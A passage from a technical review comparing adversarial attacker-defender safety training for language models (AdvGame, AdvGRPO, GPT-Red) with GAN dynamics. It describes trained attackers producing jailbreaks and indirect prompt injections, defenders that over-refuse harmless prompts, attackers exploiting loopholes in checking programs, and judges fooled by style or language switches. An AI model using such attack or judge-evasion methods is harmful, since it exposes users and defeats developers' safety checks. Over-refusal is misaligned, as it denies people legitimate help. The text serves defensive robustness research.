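Separate adapters were clearly better at 3B, about equal at 7B and somewhat worse at 14B. The 3B model also kept more of its general ability with separate adapters, averaging 74% accuracy on five reasoning tests, compared with 67% with Self-RedTeam and 75% before training.

Small differences in such tables mean little, because the tests vary so much between research groups. For Self-RedTeam's 7B Qwen model on WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 49%, La Malfa and colleagues 73%, and Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge, 41%.

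Separate adapters were also less stable. One 7B run with larger adapters still improved on the original model at step 50 but had collapsed by step 100. It then answered only 3% of harmless test questions, and the judge counted every WildJailbreak attack as a success. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically produced rows of exclamation marks. They credit shared weights with making training more stable, so separating the roles may reduce that stability.

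## AdvGame and AdvGRPO, two language models trained against each other

Like a GAN, AdvGame trains two networks that share no weights. Paulus and colleagues at Meta introduced it in December 2025. AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in June 2026, also trains separate weights for each player. Both systems need extra measures to make joint training work, and several of these look like GAN remedies. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in this setting, but Bullwinkel and colleagues built their system on it.

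### A round of AdvGame

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed request and rewrites it as two different prompts.
2. A judge checks whether each prompt keeps the seed's intent. A prompt that doesn't always loses to one that does.
3. The defender writes two responses to each faithful prompt.
4. The judge picks the better response to each prompt. For a harmless seed this is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed it is the better deflection, which engages with the topic but withholds the dangerous details.
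5. The judge compares the two prompts by the responses they drew, and picks the better attack.

Both models then learn from these winners and losers with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that SODA used. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

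The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred response. The update strength is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when $m$ reaches 2, so a preference the model has already learned has little further effect.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's paired GAN loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with discriminator scores in place of the log ratios. The two losses are alike only in form, because DPO computes its scores from the probabilities of the model it is training, so no gradient has to pass through the text.

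### Swapped rewards

Paulus and colleagues argue that negating the defender's reward, as a zero-sum game does, makes the attacker's task too easy, because it could succeed by making the defender write gibberish. Their scoring guide for deflections puts unreadable responses in the same band as full compliance, 0 to 2 out of 10. They therefore give the attacker the defender's reward for the opposite kind of seed. On a harmful seed the attacker earns more when the defender complies, and on a harmless one when it deflects. With illustrative scores for a harmful seed:

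| Defender's response | Defender's reward (deflection) | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward if swapped (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the rewards were negated, the attacker would earn as much when the defender produces gibberish as when it complies. Swapped rewards give the attacker nothing for gibberish, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The argument is convincing for this judge, but none of the published ablations negates the rewards, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The risk that the attacker will aim for gibberish also depends on how the defender is rewarded. The safety classifier in Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum system of Liu and colleagues, would probably label gibberish harmless, so that system's attacker would have less reason to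 elicit it.

The non-saturating GAN loss also replaces a negated objective with a separate one, but it only strengthens the generator's gradient and leaves its goal unchanged. Swapping changes which responses the attacker is rewarded for eliciting. It doesn't remove the conflict that makes players circle, because the defender still loses 9 points and the attacker gains 10 when a response moves from a good deflection to full compliance.

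### An attacker that looks one step ahead

In step 5, the judge compares the two prompts using only the better of the defender's two responses to each. DPO will then make those responses more likely, so the attacker in effect plays against a slightly improved defender. The comparison favors reliable attacks over lucky ones, because an attack gets through only if both responses are harmful. That happens 25% of the time for an attack that works half the time, and 81% of the time for one that works 90% of the time.

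Paulus and colleagues call this an optimistic attacker, an idea they took from optimistic algorithms, but it differs from the optimistic update used for GANs. In the GAN update, both players correct their steps using their last two gradients, which makes them spiral inward in the bilinear game. In AdvGame, only the attacker looks ahead. If player $x$ looks ahead in the bilinear game, its rule becomes $x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta y_{k+1}$, the same as letting $y$ move first in alternating updates. That prevents an outward spiral but doesn't produce an inward one. The rule made AdvGame's final defender only slightly better.

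### Results on Qwen

Paulus and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender against an attacker that started from the same model. The table gives attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts. Automated methods wrote the HarmBench attacks in advance.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
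| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No EMA | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and EMA | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

The DPO defender kept most of its usefulness. It answered 94% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 100%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 55.5 to 61.3. Attacks designed against the defender also succeeded less often. PAIR, which uses a language model to refine a prompt over repeated attempts, succeeded 7% of the time, down from 45%. AdvGame trained only on readable attacks, and GCG, which uses the defender's gradients to search for often unreadable strings, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%.

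With ten attempts per request, the trained attacker succeeded against the original Qwen model on 56% of HarmBench requests and against the defender it trained against on 11%.

Training against an attacker that learned only the output format, and not how to attack better, produced between 82% and 99% of the improvement on the three tests. Fixed attacks also explained most of Self-RedTeam's gains. A defender can therefore learn a great deal from an attacker that doesn't improve, whereas a GAN is useless if its generator doesn't learn. An attacker that did learn to attack better still halved the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak.

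### Training on text from averaged weights

During AdvGame training, exponential moving average (EMA) versions of the attacker and defender write all the prompts and responses, and the current versions learn from that text. GAN developers also average a generator's weights, but the two networks still train against each other's current versions.

Paulus and colleagues took this from Nash-MD, in which a policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model. Sampling from such a mixture is impractical for large models, so they approximate it with the EMA, using a decay rate of 0.95. This normally means that each step keeps 95% of the old average, so the average covers roughly the last 20 steps. (The printed formula gives the newest weights 95% instead, but that average would barely differ from the current model, and removing it could hardly have such a large effect.) Under the normal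 reading, the starting weights make up less than 1% of the average after 100 steps. For most of a run of up to 1,000 steps, the EMA is therefore a delayed copy of the current model and no longer a mixture with the reference model.

This delay, like a pool of old answers, should make circling worse. If each player in the bilinear game reacts to the other's EMA (decay rate 0.95, step size 0.1), their distance from the equilibrium grows by 2.9% per step, compared with 0.5% for plain simultaneous updates. But AdvGame did much worse without the EMA, so circling was probably not its main problem.

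Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model training on its own latest output can overfit to recent changes, which the exponential moving average (EMA) smooths out. That problem could occur even if only one model is learning. Removing the EMA while the attacker is frozen would test this explanation, because cycling requires both players to learn.

With GRPO, the EMA left the defender easier to attack on HarmBench and DAN than it was before training. A policy gradient assumes that the samples come from the model being updated, whereas DPO can learn from a pair of responses written by any model. Averaging therefore does not stabilize every attacker-defender system.

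### Low attack success through refusal

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model shows why attack success rates aren't enough to judge a defender:

| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 41.0 |
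| AdvGame with GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 45.6% | 20.7 |

GRPO produced the defender with the lowest attack success rate, but that defender failed to help with more than half of the harmless prompts, and its general usefulness fell sharply. It refused mostly because of a prompt's form. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, it still answered 81%, compared with 84% before training.

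The DPO defender also refused too often on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the attacker, which probably wrote too few harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusal behavior removed as the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such a model, without further training, had a success rate of only 14% against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench.

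Harmless prompts correspond to a GAN's real data. If a discriminator labels everything fake, its loss penalizes the error on every real sample. A defender that refuses everything that looks like a jailbreak is penalized in the same way only if some harmless training prompts look like jailbreaks.

Other defenses did far better on DAN. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, so the attacker can follow a gradient, as a GAN's generator does. This method reduced DAN's success rate to 0% on a closely related Llama model, but that model scored only 15% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 72% for AdvGame's defender.

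### How AdvGRPO trains its two models

AdvGRPO updates one model for ten steps while the other stays frozen, then switches. Each defender batch is half attacks and half harmless requests taken directly from a dataset.

GANs can be trained by alternating between the two players, and the same mathematics applies. In the bilinear game, ten steps by one player against a frozen opponent equal one step ten times as long. The players still circle, and they spiral outward if ten times the learning rate exceeds 2. Longer turns therefore do not make that game more stable.

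The attacker's reward for prompt quality has half the weight of its reward for the harm the prompt draws out. (Attackers that reason before writing also earn a reward for focused reasoning.) If the rewards are added before they are normalized, differences in quality can outweigh differences in harm. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts with harm scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 and quality scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sums are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The last sum is below average, so GRPO would discourage the only prompt that drew out any harm.

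AdvGRPO instead uses a method called GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them. The four totals become −1.08, −0.08, −0.08 and 1.23, and the partly successful prompt has the highest total. GDPO then rescales the totals across the batch.

Like the non-saturating loss, this strengthens the signal for an attacker that is losing badly. But the non-saturating loss changes how steeply the reward depends on a discriminator's score, while GDPO only rescales differences between sampled scores. GDPO can also magnify a difference of 0.1 that is just a judge's error.

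### The attacker's head start

Neither kind of normalization helps if all the scores in a group are equal, since the group then gives no gradient. To see how often this might happen, suppose that each of eight attacks either succeeds or fails:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Groups of eight with no gradient |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 99% | 92% |

AdvGRPO's graded scores make exact ties rarer, and the quality reward can still teach the attacker to write better prompts. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates if both models start without attack training, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than discovering a strong one. The defender then also learns little, because almost all its responses to attacks earn the same high reward.

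The attacker therefore trains alone against a frozen target before joint training begins. Attacker-only training against GPT-4.1 raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker's success rate on HarmBench from 29% to 70%. When joint training starts, the defender faces attacks that sometimes work, so its responses earn different rewards.

The closest GAN parallel to a group of attacks that all score exactly 0 is an overconfident discriminator. However, that discriminator may still rank the fakes correctly, and a different loss can recover the ranking. The identical attack scores contain no ranking to recover, so the only options are to sample more attacks, add another reward or change the balance between the attacker and defender.

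The head start changes the balance between attacker and defender, a remedy also used in GANs. GAD warmed up its student for the same reason, and SeqGAN failed when its generator had too little pretraining. But too long a head start could also stop learning, because an attacker that nearly always succeeds leaves the defender without a gradient, as the last row of the table shows.

In joint training, the attacker first earned high rewards while the defender did poorly. As the defender improved, both models' rewards fluctuated, then settled after about 500 steps. That is also the maximum run length, so the curves can't rule out a slow cycle. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the version of the defender from when the attack score levels off, because they expect further training to overfit it to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. A level curve may therefore mean that the attacker has stopped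 finding new attacks, not that the two models have reached an equilibrium.

### Which parts of AdvGRPO matter

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the average attack success rate and the standard deviation across seeds:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
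| Rewards added before normalization | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| Models switch after every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
| No head start | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |

The full method has the lowest average on every test, but three seeds are too few to establish most of these differences. Without the head start, for example, the success rate on WildJailbreak was 10 points higher, but it varied by 17 points between runs. The larger variation suggests that separate normalization and the head start make results more predictable. The length of each turn seems to matter least, as one would expect from the bilinear game. None of the versions updates both models simultaneously, so the experiment doesn't show whether alternation is necessary.

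### Is GRPO unstable here?

In AdvGame, the GRPO variant's rewards fluctuated strongly, and the defender's validation reward declined during training. The DPO variant's curves were smoother and higher. Bullwinkel and colleagues reply that GRPO can be stable, citing their ablation, in which every version stayed helpful on harmless prompts throughout training.

The teams measure different things. AdvGRPO's rewards also fluctuated for hundreds of steps. AdvGame's GRPO defender still answered 94% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts when trained from Qwen, so it might have passed the helpfulness test too. The defender trained from Llama would have failed, but Bullwinkel and colleagues trained only Qwen defenders.

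AdvGame's comparison of DPO and GRPO also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The main DPO version uses a judge that compares two responses and an EMA that generates the training text, while the GRPO version has neither. When DPO used separate scores instead of comparisons, its success rate on HarmBench was 14.1%, almost the same as GRPO's 14.9%. Without the EMA, DPO did worse than GRPO on two of the three tests. DPO's advantage may therefore come mostly from the judge and being able to use the EMA. Paulus and colleagues say better settings or rewards might improve GRPO.

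It is less clear why AdvGRPO succeeded. Its ablation suggests that separate normalization, ten-step turns and the head start are not individually essential, since training stayed stable when any one of them was removed. One plausible reason is that its judge is GPT-4.1, while AdvGame's is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another is that half of each defender batch in AdvGRPO consists of harmless prompts from a fixed dataset, like a GAN's real samples, which may steady the defender. In AdvGame the attacker disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so everything the defender trains on keeps changing.

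Wallace and colleagues also describe their self-play training as "healthy and stable", which supports joint training in general. Settling the question about GRPO would require running both algorithms with the same judge, prompts and schedule.

We can't tell from the published scores which system is better. Bullwinkel and colleagues print AdvGame's results beside their own, and both systems score 4.7% on HarmBench when AdvGRPO uses a 14-billion-parameter attacker. But the untrained Qwen model scores 18.8% in their tests and 31.6% in AdvGame's. The untrained model's scores also differ on XSTest, where a higher score means a more helpful model. It scored 96% in AdvGRPO's tests and 82% in AdvGame's. After training, AdvGRPO's defender scored 94% and AdvGame's scored 81%, so each method lowered the score by only one or two points.

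### Stable rewards, narrow attacks

AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few framings, most often a request for help with a thriller or crime novel. One of the two remedies that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each prompt, where the attacker usually sets up its framing. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales the updates for individual tokens so that their total effect on entropy is close to zero. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1:

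| Remedy | Token entropy | Attack success | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

An entropy of 1.02 is like choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens at each position, and 1.60 is like choosing among about 5. The higher entropy mostly changed surface details of the attacks. Some prompts described a documentary or a training course instead of a novel, but they still placed the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A slightly stronger bonus made the text incoherent. OPEFO changed almost nothing because the updates were already nearly balanced.

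GPT-4.1 stayed frozen in this comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which also explains why other attackers collapsed against frozen targets. They suspect that the narrow attacks also explain why their defender was weak on DAN, where 24% of attacks still succeeded.

They propose rewarding strategies that differ from others in the same group or in earlier rounds, but have not tested this. Comparing attacks within a group would be a real counterpart to minibatch discrimination and packing in GANs. For an attacker, though, the comparison would have to treat differently worded prompts as similar when they use the same strategy.

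## GPT-Red, one attacker trained against many defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a few framings even though its defender kept learning. GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, trains one attacker against a population of defenders. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has documented.

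GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which makes a model follow instructions that it should ignore. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's rules with a message. An indirect injection is placed in material that the defender reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file.

### One training iteration

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It works as an agent that can write files, run code and try out drafts on the defender. Each iteration goes as follows:

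1. The program draws a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The program discards the test runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
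5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores both models.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red's attacker can write drafts (step 3), while AdvGRPO's attacker gets one attempt per prompt. Wallace and colleagues tested whether drafting helps, using an attacker they had not trained. For the same number of queries to the defender, repeatedly revising one attack worked better than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

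A defender's behavior varies from run to run, so a draft that worked once by luck may fail in step 5. This favors reliable attacks, as does the lookahead in AdvGame. Drafting should also lead to fewer scenarios in which every attack fails and the attacker learns nothing.

### Validity checks and rewards

Programs do some of the checking in step 4, and language models do the rest. The attacker may change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and some scenarios also fix the format or limit the length. An image that replaces a search result must keep the facts the defender needs for its task. Without these rules, the attacker could earn rewards by editing things a real attacker can't reach. GAN training doesn't need this step, because any image the generator produces is a legitimate sample.

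GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, which are meant to elicit harmful answers. For jailbreaks, the checks reject an attack if it already contains the harmful content and the model only has to translate it, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

The rewards depend on the kind of attack:

| Attack | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
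|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A program checks whether the defender broke a rule | Often the exact opposite |
| Indirect injection | The attack achieved its goal | The defender ignored the attack and finished its task |
| Jailbreak | A rubric measures how close the response is to a maximally harmful answer | Higher for a lower rubric score |

The indirect injection game is not zero-sum, because neither model succeeds if the defender ignores the attack but fails at its task. A defender therefore can't do well by abandoning its task whenever something looks suspicious.

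The programmatic checks resemble a GAN's labels more closely than a judge's opinion does, because whether a response contains a secret number is a matter of fact, like whether an image came from the dataset. But some attackers still learned to exploit ambiguities in the rules or in the checking program.

### Telling progress from a cycle

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller runs on direct injections. The attacker was an internal model without the usual safety training, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. The attack success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found a new one, a pattern the researchers call healthy.

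A cycle would produce the same pattern. In the matching-pennies example, where the defender can block one attack only by admitting the other, the success rate also falls and recovers although neither player makes lasting progress. The way to tell the two apart is to save both models at regular intervals and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. For matching pennies, with versions saved every quarter turn from an eighth of a turn onward, the success rates are:

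| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Attacker 2 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Attacker 3 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Attacker 4 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The diagonal pairs each attacker with the defender it was training against, so it shows the same values as a training curve: 25%, 75%, 25%, 75%. The columns show the cycle. Against defender 1, attacker 2 does much better than attacker 1, but attacker 4 does only as well as attacker 1.

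The success rate would rise down every column if the attacker were steadily improving, and fall from left to right along every row if the defender were. An attacker that had forgotten its old skills would do well near the diagonal but poorly in the bottom left corner, where late attackers are tested against early defenders.

In Wallace and colleagues' version of this table, the earliest attackers were weak, and later attackers did better against all the saved defenders, with few exceptions. This is stronger evidence against cycling than the reward curves of Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO, because a slow cycle could also produce those curves.

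But the table covers only one task, and it could miss a cycle longer than the run. In matching pennies, for example, if the attacker starts by always using A and the defender starts evenly split, later attackers do at least as well as earlier ones against every saved defender for the first half of the cycle. The success rate would dip only once in that time, but GPT-Red's smaller runs showed repeated dips. A slow cycle of this simple kind is therefore an unlikely explanation, if the dips and the table come from comparable runs.

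Separate tests show that the defender improved too. Its resistance to direct injections outside its training set rose almost steadily. By the end, it was also more robust than defenders trained against either of two frozen attackers, one of which could test its drafts.

### One defender or many

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Collapse was also more likely when only the attacker learned, as earlier work on frozen targets would suggest. Attackers trained that way did well against their own target but worse against others. Wallace and colleagues describe both findings but do not publish the results.

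A small example shows how a population can help. Suppose attack A works 90% of the time on the first defender and 10% on the second, attack B does the reverse, and attack C works 60% of the time on both. An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart does best by always using C, since A and B average only 50%. If it can test drafts first, it can use A on the first defender and B on the second, and succeed 90% of the time.

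So a population of defenders alone may not prevent collapse. The attacker also needs a way to find out which defender it faces. Highly robust defenders help by resisting attacks like C, which would otherwise work on every defender.

Wallace and colleagues tested for this kind of specialization by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had adapted at least some of them to particular defenders.

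Lee and colleagues treated poor transfer as a fault because their attacker's prompts were almost identical. Poor transfer is a better sign in the nine-defender experiment, since the same attacker could find a different attack for each model, though it might still have only one attack per defender. Wallace and colleagues report strong variety even within a single scenario, but they base this on reading examples and give no measurement.

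The evidence also comes from different setups. The saved versions in the table come from a run with a learning defender, while the transfer test used frozen defenders. The full GPT-Red run combined defender learning with a population of defenders, but no similar table for that run is public.

### GANs with several discriminators

GAN researchers also tried training against several opponents. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) introduced GMAN, which gives one generator $N$ discriminators. Each discriminator $D_i$ maximizes its own objective $V(D_i,G)$, and the generator solves

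$$\min_G F\big(V(D_1,G),\dots,V(D_N,G)\big)$$

The generator trains against whichever discriminator is currently best if $F$ is the maximum, and against all of them equally if $F$ is the mean. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) reports that GMAN produced better samples than a standard GAN in much less time.

A discriminator that is far too strong can hinder the generator's learning. *ApproxED* (2023) describes GMAN's remedy, which is to make the discriminators' combined feedback more critical as training goes on. A population of defenders could have a similar effect, because the weaker ones would give an inexperienced attacker some successes to learn from and the stronger ones would keep it learning later.

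But GMAN's discriminators all score the same sample, so the generator has to satisfy several of them at once, while an attack in GPT-Red has to beat only the defender in its scenario. *Dropout-GAN* (2018) is closer to GPT-Red because it randomly ignores some discriminators in each batch, which should encourage the generator to cover more modes. The generator still has no information about which discriminators remain before it produces a sample, like the attacker that can't tell its opponents apart.

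Extra discriminators also help a GAN for a different reason than extra defenders help an attacker. Discriminators that see the same real and generated data all have the same optimum. If all of them reached it, their mean and maximum would be identical, and the extra discriminators would add nothing. They help because each is imperfect and combining them can even out their errors. A population of defenders helps because each defender's errors are what the attacker is trained to find.

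MIX+GAN uses several generators and several discriminators, and takes a weighted average of the payoff over all pairs. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs Survey)* (2020), such mixtures guarantee that an approximate equilibrium exists, but they take a lot of computation to train. The guarantee doesn't mean that training will find the equilibrium, and GPT-Red has no comparable theorem.

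### How robust is GPT-5.6?

According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, the company finished training the attacker and then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's population. Earlier versions of the attacker had written attacks for the training of each production model since GPT-5.3.

In a recreated public competition on indirect injections, the finished attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Training explains only part of this gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it couldn't test drafts and did much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

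GPT-5.6's results vary widely between tests:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | About 0.05% succeed |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the recreated competition | Fewer than 4% succeed |
| Human attacks from the original competition | None succeed, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unseen datasets and coding tasks | Resists more than 50% in each test, and 89% in the best one |

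For part of the last row, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In these tests, the defender was marked as failing in between 11% and almost half of the attempts. Some of those failures are grading errors, since noisy labels and rewards keep any model from a perfect score. Still, the 4% figure applies to one exercise and is not a general failure rate.

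TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August average success rates for indirect attacks on the three versions of the model: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product. The recreated competition left out system-level protections, so real attacks may succeed less often. But a real attacker can try again, and if attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

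*OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an October 2026 article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. If the tests are comparable, Sol became harder to attack than its predecessor, while Luna became easier.

OpenAI trained the attacker, designed most of the tests and reported the results. Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-Red tests because the company keeps the attacker internal so that malicious users can't exploit its abilities. OpenAI also states in its announcement that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and does not resist attacks simply by refusing legitimate requests, but gives no figures.

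The results don't show that training has converged either. GPT-Red can adapt to GPT-5.6 by testing drafts, but its weights stay the same. A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and continue training the attacker against it, but Wallace and colleagues report no such experiment. They plan to train stronger attackers against future models, and scaling up the attacker's training has already uncovered new attacks that broke existing models.

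## Fixed harmfulness judges and judges trained with the players

Every success rate for GPT-Red, AdvGame and AdvGRPO depends on a separate scorer to determine whether an attack worked. In a GAN, the discriminator's output is the payoff, so there is no separate scorer. The two kinds of score behave differently during training and fail in different ways.

### What each score measures

The best discriminator's score for a sample depends on how often the generator produces such samples, so the same sample's score changes as the generator changes. Suppose one kind of image makes up 10% of the real data. It scores 0.25 when it makes up 30% of the generator's output, 0.5 at 10%, and 0.67 at 5%. Once the shares match for every kind of image, every sample scores 0.5 and the score carries no information about any of them.

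A harmfulness judge, such as the reward model in the game that La Malfa and colleagues analyse, scores each pair of prompt and response independently of both players' strategies. Working instructions for a bomb get the same score however often the defender writes them.

Fixing the judge makes the payoff stationary, meaning that a given attacker and defender have the same expected score whenever they are tested. Liu and colleagues' safety theorem and the argument for a unique equilibrium in AdvGame both assume this. A fixed judge also makes scores comparable over time. A table of saved attackers against saved defenders, like the one for GPT-Red, would mean little if the judge had changed between columns. A GAN's loss is not comparable in this way, because a value near $-\log 4$ can come from a perfect generator or from a weak discriminator.

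The cost is that the judge's errors are fixed too. Consider three attacks on the same defender in a zero-sum game:

| Attack | Defender's response | Judge's verdict | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | Harmful | The defender learns to refuse |
| B | Harmless | Harmful | The attacker repeats the attack, and the defender learns to avoid a harmless answer |
| C | Harmful | Harmless | The attacker drops the attack, and the defender goes on complying |

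The error on attack B, a false positive, inflates the attack success rate and can teach the defender to refuse too much. The error on attack C, a false negative, is more dangerous. The attacker gets no reward for exposing the weakness and the defender gets no penalty for having it, so training doesn't push either to change. Training could reach an exact equilibrium while the defender remains vulnerable to C.

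### How often judges err

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of responses, and agreement is high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the kind of text that red teaming produces. It ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance.

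People rated only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. It also removed harmful responses that the first judge missed. The difficult cases that remain are the ones that matter in training, because an attacker earns its reward from responses that a judge flags.

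People seem to have found only about 22% of the flagged responses harmful. (The paper seems to have swapped the two percentages, judging by its counts and its distribution of ratings.) Many of the rest came from methods that sample heavily. One such method, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and the errors are independent, 1,000 tries produce at least one false success 63% of the time, and 10,000 tries almost always do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N gained disproportionately from such errors.

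The paper's correction multiplies a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. Precision isn't a constant, however. It falls as the defender improves, even if the judge doesn't change. Take a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| Responses that are really harmful | Attack success rate the judge reports | Precision |
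|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

Late in training, almost all of the attacker's reward would come from the judge's mistakes. The reported rate would level off at about 5% while the defender kept improving, or while the attacker learned to cause more false positives. AdvGame and AdvGRPO both report a best result of 4.7% on HarmBench. Their judges' error rates on those responses aren't known, so nobody can tell how much of that figure comes from false positives.

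In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured the opposite error, the share of harmful responses that a judge misses. Changing only the style of the responses raised that share by up to 24 percentage points. Changes meant to fool the judges made some of them label every harmful response safe. Reinforcement learning would strengthen any style that happened to lower a defender's harm score, even without any intent to fool the judge.

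Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one case of this in AdvGRPO. If a request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the defender's response are non-Latin, their program sets the reward to zero, so that the defender can't escape the judge by switching language. Another rule scores an attacker's prompt zero if it contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which suggest that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself. Such rules are reliable and take little compute, but each covers only a loophole that somebody has thought of. GPT-Red's validity checks have the same limit.

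### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, while a pairwise judge reads two and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues chose pairwise judging for AdvGame because language models are poor at using a numerical scale consistently across cases. Their judge still gives each response a score from 0 to 10, but it reads both responses before scoring either. It reads the original seed instead of the attack prompt, so the attacker has less opportunity to influence the verdict directly.

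They tested the choice by training a second version in which the judge scored the two responses separately and the higher score won. That defender let through two to four times as many attacks, and it was also less useful:

| | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (usefulness) | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.7 | 29.2 |

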